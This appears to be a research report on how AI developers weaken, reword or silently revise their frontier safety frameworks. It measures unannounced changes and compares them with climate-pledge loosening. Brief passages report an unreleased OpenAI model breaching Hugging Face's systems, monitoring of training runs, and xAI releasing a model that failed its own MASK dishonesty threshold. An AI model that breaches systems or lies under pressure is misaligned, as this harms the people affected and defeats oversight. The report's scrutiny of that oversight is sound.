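OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocks 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still keep that promise, although it would also have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed. Another developer with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards. If the rival later fixed its model, the other two could still cite each other. Section 4.3 doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the original reason for lowering them is gone.

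The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. That part of the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's model changed the decision.

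Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all referred to competitors' models in some way. Some references are only implicit. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon makes a similar comparison with "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

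Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest threshold, "critical", only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If this wording is taken literally, two companies could release equally dangerous models and neither model would cross the threshold, because an attacker could use either one.

Researchers disagree about when Google DeepMind first included a provision about competitors, apparently because they are counting different provisions. Williams and colleagues date it to version 2.0 of the company's framework, which said that DeepMind's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Zhu finds no such provision until version 3.0, which dropped that sentence but allows comparisons with particular models from competitors to inform decisions about releases.

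Competitor clauses seem most defensible when a well-known model that anyone can download already makes a given kind of misuse easy, since nobody can recall the copies. The frameworks don't limit the clauses to such cases. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had more deaths. They add that a developer that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later weakened them could struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

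### OpenAI's second framework and the release of Astra

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, left the promises in the Preparedness Framework in place but made them harder to track. According to OpenAI, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on the legal thresholds for computing power. Readers may have to check both to find out what OpenAI has promised for a particular model.

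That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the milder word "evolve" and said the company needed a broader approach that covered training as well as deployment.

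OpenAI tightened its practices before it changed the text of its framework. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work from the internet. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, it extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the monitored models' use of computing power by roughly 20%, and this expense makes the strengthening fairly credible.

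OpenAI's 2025 framework had set out detailed security controls only for models at the High level. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Zhu's collection contains no version of the framework with new commitments after April 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes a framework for its new practices as still in progress. OpenAI therefore seems to have released Astra without first making the update it had expected to make.

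An expectation is weaker than a promise, and OpenAI did keep a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter security requirements. It also strengthened the protections against harmful cyber use before releasing the model. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on whether those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI worked out the requirements after it had the model, so an outsider can't tell whether it would have set a stricter standard in advance.

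In the September post, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.

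These practices require more of OpenAI than the 2025 framework did, but a practice described only in a blog post has no version number or change log, so the company could drop it without revising its framework. The wording will also need checking when OpenAI adds it to a framework. The November post says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while the 2025 framework makes that group responsible for assessing the safeguards for a release. The post covers many decisions besides releases, so this difference doesn't necessarily weaken the commitment.

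### Google DeepMind

In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced several specific commitments with more general ones. Zhu gives these examples:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for accelerating AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
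| Safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Monitoring after release | A list of what the monitoring draws on | "post-market monitoring" |

DeepMind's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened", but the revision removed the only number from the research threshold. The "2x" was just an example, so removing it didn't clearly raise the threshold. But previously, an outsider who found that progress had doubled since 2020–2024 could have argued that DeepMind had reached it. DeepMind can now treat a doubling as too little, or a smaller increase as enough, and the new baseline of "historical rates" could refer to almost any period.

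DeepMind also narrowed the threshold by removing the word "can". Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development in this way, and version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research would have crossed the old threshold before anyone used it for that purpose. Under the new wording, a model may not cross the threshold until the acceleration has happened, which is late for a threshold meant to trigger precautions. The company could fairly reply that potential acceleration is hard to measure, as Anthropic found with its own research threshold.

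The change to the councils could be harmless, since a general phrase saves a company from revising its framework each time it reorganises or renames a committee. But an outsider can no longer use the framework to check that a particular body approved a decision. DeepMind could have avoided both problems by using the general phrase and listing the current councils in an appendix.

By contrast, DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 (April 2026), strengthened ten commitments, loosened six and added eleven. Zhu counts mixed changes as weakenings, so the count of ten may understate the improvement. DeepMind also itemised the changes in the document itself, which it had not done for version 3.0.

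### Meta

Meta's February 2025 framework labeled high-risk models "Do not release". In April 2026, the company replaced that framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which labels them "Deploy with mitigations". Meta states this change plainly in its change log.

The two rules are more alike than their labels suggest. Under the old text, Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate levels, so it could probably always release a model once the safeguards had worked. Under the new text, Meta may release a model that tested as high-risk if the company has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new default is weaker, but the standard of evidence is more explicit, although Meta still decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Zhu counts this mixed change as a weakening.

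The same revision added 57 commitments, far more than any other in the table, and strengthened slightly more existing commitments than it loosened. An addition can be anything from a "must" to a "may", so the number alone doesn't measure how much more Meta has to do. Still, mentioning only the new label would give a misleading account of the revision.

By 28 March 2025, Meta had already replaced version 1.1 of the earlier framework with a different file, also labelled 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model only as capable as the best available one. This could exclude a very capable model from a developer trying to catch up with its rivals.

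Meta made another material edit in the same file, changing the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Meta uses the second term for scenarios that could be enough to produce a catastrophe, so this edit may have made the rule stricter. The version number stayed at 1.1, so people who downloaded the file in February and in April could have quoted different promises while correctly citing the same version.

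Zhu compared archived copies of files and computed a digital fingerprint for each one, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced in this way. Only Meta's two edits on the list were material. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired broken text.

Within two days of publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI deleted "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped it identify topics for its biological-weapons filters. The abbreviation usually refers to a government AI safety or security institute. Zhu doesn't count the edit as material. It may have corrected a mistake about who took part, but xAI didn't explain it.

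### Microsoft and Naver

In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements to the document "every six months". Since February 2026 it has promised to do so "at least every twelve months". In the change log, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", a phrase that doesn't show that the reviews became less frequent.

Outsiders can check this reason against the EU's code of practice, which requires developers that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months. That requirement explains the length of Microsoft's new interval. But it sets only a minimum frequency, so it doesn't explain why Microsoft needed to stop reviewing its framework twice a year.

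Naver also gave up a fixed schedule. In 2024 it aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The July 2026 version of its framework relies on assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. In a press release, the company said it was replacing a single criterion based on performance with separate ones for context, use case and impact. This could well be an improvement, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous in every use. But a quarterly deadline is much easier to check than a judgement about context.

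### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of what it changed. In August 2025 it weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. A reader could find this out only by comparing the new text with the previous draft.

xAI's June 2026 revision removed a numerical threshold that anyone could check. Until then, the company's criterion for releasing a model was a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. It had also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. Under the new version, xAI instead decides whether each risk it identifies is acceptable by applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security.

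The old criterion was undemanding, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and still pass. The new approach covers every risk that xAI identifies, so it could be stricter. "Systemic risk" is a term from the EU's AI Act, and xAI may have rewritten the passage with European regulators in mind. But under the old criterion, anyone could tell from a published score above 50% that a model had failed, and the new wording sets no such threshold. xAI could have kept the 50% threshold as a minimum requirement alongside the broader assessment.

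Between August and December 2025, xAI strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened only one. The company gave no account of these changes, so outsiders have to find the improvements themselves, as well as the weakening.

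## How much of the change to AI safety frameworks do developers announce?

Most developers publish some account of what they changed when they revise a safety framework. But Zhu estimates that they clearly announce only about a third of their material changes, mention another third too vaguely for a reader to tell what changed, and don't mention the rest.

This is the first systematic measurement of how openly developers revise their frameworks. Its percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests, mainly because AI models did much of the classification and because vague announcements are hard to distinguish from clear ones.

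### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 files covering every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. The files cover nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them in full: the ten revisions described above by other developers, and Anthropic's large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026.

For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the old text, looked for the passage that replaced each one, and then searched the new text for commitments that the old one lacked. This produced 710 commitments. For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Posts that employees write in a personal capacity don't count as the company's account, so Karnofsky's long defence of Anthropic's version 3.0 has no effect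 on the results.

Each change received one of three codes:

- **Announced** means that the reader would learn both things. Meta wrote in its change log that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced** means that the company mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework, when it was halving the frequency.
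- **Silent** means that the company published an account and didn't mention even the type of commitment. OpenAI's footnote exempting some modified models from extra safeguards is an example.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account doesn't identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

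Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The lenient rate counts only the unannounced changes and is 30% (118 ÷ 392). The strict rate also counts the partly announced changes and is 64% (252 ÷ 392).

xAI made the other four revisions and published no accounts of them. Zhu leaves these revisions out of the rate, which makes the industry look somewhat more open than it is. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

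However, the 64% of changes that were silent or partly announced include many that a company would have no reason to hide. Of these 252 changes, 94 added new commitments, 28 strengthened existing ones, and 130, or about half, weakened them.

Zhu's definition of an announcement is also fairly generous. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to delete a model's weights if it couldn't secure them well enough. Anthropic didn't name this promise when it announced version 3.0, but it did say it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counts this as an announcement because Anthropic identified a class of commitments and indicated that it was loosening them. Readers would still have had to compare the old and new policies to learn that the promise about weights was gone.

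A more important unannounced change came in Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite, which made a pause a last resort. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision.

The rate gives every change equal weight, so it doesn't measure whether a company announced the changes that matter most. In February 2026 Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitments, by far the biggest change in version 3.0. The strict rate for that revision is still 67%, because the company didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes. For example, it never mentioned dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

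The result also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company loosens five security rules but writes only that it "updated its security section", Zhu could count five partly announced changes, one for each rule, or just one for the whole section. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

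Nobody has calculated the same rate for other kinds of corporate policy, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Changelogs, announcements and redlines

Some developers explain their revisions in an itemised changelog, and others in a narrative, usually a blog post. Anthropic has also published redlines, which mark every difference between two versions.

| Revision | Form | Words | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate |
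|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
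| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily cover more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about forty times as long as Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1, but DeepMind clearly announced a larger share of its changes. Anthropic used most of the space to give its reasons.

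Itemised accounts had a strict rate of 61%, slightly better than the 70% for narratives. With only eight revisions, this difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu checked all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narratives, and 13% of them produced a gap at least as large.

Zhu gives more weight to another pattern, that companies listing more separate items tended to have lower strict rates of silent change. The rank correlation was −0.58, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact reverses. But a company that makes more changes usually has more to list, and the correlation nearly disappears (−0.13) when Zhu uses items per material change instead. It seems plausible that listing more changes leaves fewer of them silent, but these eight cases don't establish it.

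The redlines are a better test of what a fuller account can add. Anthropic has published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Because a redline shows every change, Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero. Zhu checked this by tracing 61 commitments from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four weakenings and one addition, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's two ordinary written accounts of the same revision omitted one of these changes and described another only vaguely.

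The zero is partly true by definition, as Zhu acknowledges. The strict standard requires other companies to tell readers which way a commitment moved, but a redline shows only the old and new words. Anthropic didn't state the direction of two of the five changes anywhere. A careful reader could work out the direction from the marked text, which had only fifteen edited passages, six of them trivial. That would be much harder with a long rewrite like version 3.0.

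Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has the opposite problem. Its changelog covers four versions, but when Zhu collected the files, the first three were no longer on the document's website, so outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account of the changes against the old texts.

Zhu also compared revisions made before and after California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show anything about the law's effect, but they give no sign that developers became more open.

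### Do developers announce weakenings less clearly?

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share stays between 67% and 78% if you leave out any one developer.

Two of Zhu's rules raise this figure. One is to count mixed changes as weakenings. Excluding the 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings to 70%, and counting them all as strengthenings would still leave it at about 58%.

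The treatment of new commitments matters more. Developers added 173 commitments across the twelve revisions, and Zhu leaves these out of the 75% because they have no earlier version to compare with. If each one counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all material changes. That calculation is too favorable to developers, since some additions only describe what a company "may" do, and a third of them come from a single revision by Meta. But the 75% alone exaggerates how much the frameworks have shrunk, because developers added new promises while mostly loosening their old ones.

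The more striking claim is that developers are quieter about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's counts can be broken down further:

| Type of change | Total | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |
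| Added | 151 | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) |

If any mention of a change counts as announcing it, developers failed to announce weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, at 33% and 30%. But they described strengthenings more clearly. They gave the direction of the change for 26 of the 38 strengthenings they mentioned (68%), compared with 57 of the 126 weakenings (45%).

Much of this gap comes from Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, all 23 weakenings were silent or partly announced, but only six of the 17 strengthenings were. Without DeepMind, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, so the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to about six.

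Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the original would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). That test treats every change as independent, but all the changes in one revision share the same changelog, probably written by the same few people. The result therefore looks more certain than it is. Zhu raises this problem when comparing changelogs with narratives, and it applies here too.

It is fairer to compare weakenings with strengthenings within each revision. Developers left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were a coin toss, a result of seven or more would happen about 3.5% of the time. But some of these comparisons use very little data. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and for Anthropic's version 3.0 the gap is two percentage points, based on four strengthenings. The pattern is suggestive, but a few more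 revisions could easily strengthen or remove it.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Companies could fail to announce changes without trying to hide anything. In her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from having all the relevant information. The people who write an AI company's changelog know which changes they meant to make, but they may not know that a lawyer shortened a list in one section or that the security team reworded a footnote in another.

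If structural secrecy were the whole explanation, changelogs would omit many changes, but they would omit flattering ones as often as unflattering ones. Decoupling, the gap between the policy an organisation displays and what it does, would make weakenings harder to see than strengthenings, because the company would want outsiders to notice its new safeguards more than the promises it had loosened.

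Some of Zhu's results fit structural secrecy well. Developers tend to describe a revision by theme, which left a third of all changes only partly announced. They also omitted strengthenings almost as often as weakenings, as you would expect if they had lost track of the details.

The strict result fits decoupling better, as Zhu argues. The lenient result doesn't necessarily contradict this. A company that wanted to play down a weakening might describe it vaguely rather than omit it, so that it could later say it had disclosed the change. Microsoft's "adjusting" could be such a description, although it's also an ordinary word for changing a schedule.

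But a difference in clarity can also have innocent causes. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may be enthusiastic about the new safeguards they worked on. A company may also loosen twenty commitments at once to make its framework less prescriptive and describe the changes in one sentence, while giving a new audit a sentence of its own. Published texts can't show which of these happened, and Zhu doesn't infer intent from them.

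### The AI models that did the coding

A Claude model first coded the commitments using a written codebook. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them and changing one.

To test the results, Zhu had the same model repeat the whole job three times without seeing the earlier codes. On 249 rows, at least one new run differed from Zhu's codes. Zhu went through those rows again, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

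Zhu's corrections lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly by moving 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. The corrections made developers look better, which is somewhat reassuring because Zhu had designed the study and expected to find silence. But the lenient rate should be treated as rough, since it fell 23 points when the same documents were reread.

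Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They almost always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material and which way it went, but agreed less about whether the company had announced it. On that question, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

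Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. On the sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for Zhu's. They put the share of weakenings at 77–78%, compared with Zhu's 85%. The broad findings are therefore similar whichever coder's codes are used. But the claim that developers are quieter about weakenings depends on the distinction between full and partial announcements, where the codes differed most.

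All the coders were Claude models following the same codebook, so they could share the same mistakes. They might also be lenient towards Anthropic, which makes Claude. There is no obvious sign of this, since they classed 82% and 93% of the changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's two revisions as weakenings, both above the average, but the true figures could be higher still. Zhu has published the texts and every code, so human coders could settle much of this with fairly little work.

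### What scores of frameworks and companies measure

Other researchers have graded AI developers' frameworks or conduct. Most of these grades cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether a company used to promise more.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Any of the developers could score 54% by copying the best existing answer to each criterion.

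The scores measure what the frameworks contain, so a company can score well and then break its promises, or score badly while doing careful work that it doesn't document. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

A single score can miss whether a developer dropped a commitment or never made one. In one of their lowest results, Stelling and colleagues scored no developer above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. They note that OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated workstream for this. OpenAI had dropped that commitment, but it scored almost the same as most of the others, which had apparently never made one.

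Scores also go out of date when a company revises its text. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause. Microsoft received 90% for explaining its governance, partly because it promised reviews every six months, but it has since weakened that promise.

Scoring each new version would help, and Stelling and colleagues did some of this when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the project. For example, DeepMind lost marks for making its thresholds less precise. The researchers concluded that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without changelogs and reasons for the changes. But even with repeated scoring, the total can hide a revision. If a developer's score falls from 75% to 25% on one criterion and rises from 25% to 75% on another of equal weight, its total stays the same.

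This seems to have happened in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, publishes about twice a year. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The indicators cover much more than frameworks, including safety tests, whistleblowing, lobbying and military work. Anthropic again came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

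Anthropic had also received a C+ in the previous edition, before it dropped its promise to pause. Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+, even though the reviewers thought it had retreated from its commitments about pausing. Readers could not have learned of either change from the grades alone.

The reviewers' comments are much more useful for this purpose. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These findings are expert judgements rather than a count of changes, and the Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also used evidence that SaferAI had collected about the frameworks, so its findings partly overlap with those of Stelling and colleagues.

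The choice of reviewers may matter too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. That may partly explain Mistral's grade, but it has little bearing on whether the four leading developers loosened their promises, which readers can check by reading the texts.

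### Did companies keep their White House pledges?

The 2023 White House commitments offer a different kind of test, because the government published a common text that no company could rewrite alone. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises, covering:

- testing their models by trying to make them misbehave
- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights
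- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated images and audio
- reporting publicly on what their models can and can't do
- researching risks to society
- using AI to address major social problems

The companies intended to follow these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it said. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

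Some of these scores are poor measures of effort. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them received full marks automatically because they made no image or audio models. The paper also gives two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% in one part and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues score at zero in one place and 100% in the other.

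The study shows how much evidence companies had published about their conduct by the end of 2024. It doesn't cover what they did afterwards or whether they had started doing less. A company that stopped a practice in 2023 and one that never began it could both receive a zero. A later study using the same questions could show whether companies were following an unchanged text less closely.

### Watching for changes between versions

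The Midas Project comes closest to tracking changes as they happen. Its dashboard, Watchtower, includes edits that companies didn't announce, and Zhu describes it as the nearest thing to a study of silent revisions. But Watchtower lists notable cases and doesn't count all the changes companies made, so it can't show what share of them were unannounced. The Midas Project also campaigns for stricter rules, which could influence which cases it highlights.

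Comparing a company's conduct with its framework can reveal when the company has reinterpreted a promise without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "High" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both thought the original wording was clear.

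xAI did something similar in August 2025, a week after it published its rule against releasing models that lied in half or more of the tests on the MASK benchmark. Its new model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9%. xAI released it anyway and explained that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

In both cases, when a model was ready for release, the company narrowed what its promise covered. Zhu's method wouldn't detect either change, because the text of the framework stayed the same.

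## Do AI developers loosen pledges by the same mechanisms as companies with climate targets?

AI developers and companies with climate targets loosen their pledges in similar ways, but the only close match is narrowing what a pledge covers. Changes to baselines, wording and visibility are only partly alike in the two fields, and moving a deadline has no real equivalent in AI. Mergers and restructurings could change an AI safety pledge much as they change a climate target, but the documents in the best-known cases don't show that this happened.

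### Comparing the mechanisms

In this table, a match is close if both changes loosen a promise in the same way, and partial if the effect is similar but something important differs. The grades describe how the changes work, not how often companies make them.

| Mechanism | Climate example | AI example | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A company resets its base year after its emissions have grown | Google DeepMind replaces "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" | Partial |
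| Boundary | Wells Fargo drops financed emissions and keeps a goal for its own operations | Meta drops models that only match the best existing ones | Close |
| Date | UBS moves its net-zero year from 2025 to 2035 | Microsoft reviews its framework every twelve months instead of every six | Absent |
| Strength | Volvo Cars changes 75% to 65–75% | DeepMind changes "will be updated" to "may be updated" | Partial |
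| Disappearance | 320 companies stop reporting to CDP on unmet 2020 targets | Anthropic moves its security-audit promises to another document | Partial |

If a company resets the base year of its climate target, anyone with the old and new figures can calculate how much more it may emit. No one can do the same for DeepMind's change to its research threshold, because the company removed the reference period instead of changing it. A similarly vague climate target would promise a 40% cut "from historical levels" without naming a year. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds across twelve revisions, and observes that these commitments repeatedly lost a numerical reference point.

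Anthropic's new reference pace for its own research threshold is more like a change of base year in a climate target. If the new pace is 30% higher than the 2018–2024 average it replaced, a "doubling" now means 2.6 times that average instead of twice.

An AI safety pledge with a competitor clause depends on rivals' models, so it can loosen without anyone revising it. A climate target would work the same way if a company promised to keep its emissions 20% below its competitors' average, because it could then emit more whenever that average rose.

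Companies with climate targets and AI developers are most alike in how they narrow what their pledges cover. Wells Fargo removed part of its Scope 3 emissions and Meta removed some models, and each kept a promise about the rest. The main difference is that outsiders can often estimate the emissions a company has excluded, whereas Meta's edit might have excluded anywhere from no models to nearly all of them, depending on how far behind its rivals Meta turned out to be.

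Microsoft will review its framework less often, which is more like a company publishing its emissions every two years instead of every year than like UBS giving itself ten more years to reach an outcome. A review also doesn't have to change anything. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, complains that the company promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year but hadn't updated it for 17 months. OpenAI promised only a review and a possible update, so it could have kept the promise without changing the framework.

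When an AI developer raises a capability threshold, it delays the point at which costly safeguards become compulsory, as a later deadline would. Anthropic probably did this when it replaced its AI R&D-4 threshold with a much higher one. But nobody can say how many years the change adds without knowing how fast the models will improve.

DeepMind's wording, "may be updated if deemed necessary", sets no minimum, so it is closer in strength to Constellation Energy's condition, "subject to policy support", than to Volvo Cars' range, which still has a minimum of 65%. Softer verbs aren't the main way developers loosen their frameworks. Zhu decided against coding the strength of the wording alone, because most material changes affected the scope of a commitment, who carries it out or what follows from it.

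xAI's June 2026 revision combined several of these mechanisms. In its December framework, xAI (2025) had a second numerical criterion alongside the one for dishonesty: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also wrote that it "utilizes" public benchmarks for dangerous knowledge. In the new framework, xAI (2026) drops the 1-in-20 limit and "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks to measure resistance to helping with such weapons. But it also adds harmful manipulation to its main risks and promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The December text had allowed that a model's benefits might outweigh a risk found by a particular benchmark. The company therefore widened the boundary and made the final condition firmer, while removing the numbers that would have helped an outsider check it.

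Anthropic's audit promises didn't disappear as completely as the 320 climate targets. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy described plans for independent validation of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its security controls, and regular tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu traced what remains of these plans to a sentence in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Much of the detail is gone, but readers who know about the second document can still find that sentence. For a missing climate target, they may not even learn whether the company met it.

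### Do pledges survive mergers and hiring deals?

When a company sells a factory, accounting rules determine how to adjust its base year. AI developers have no equivalent rules for their safety frameworks. A deal could leave a pledge with a company that no longer builds the relevant models, or give a developer new models that its pledge doesn't cover.

The AI start-up Inflection had a fairly strict policy before many of its staff left. In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), it promised not to launch a model that failed its internal safety standards. An in-house safety team could require the company to delay a launch or scrap a feature. The policy doesn't cover what would happen if that team left or another company took over the work.

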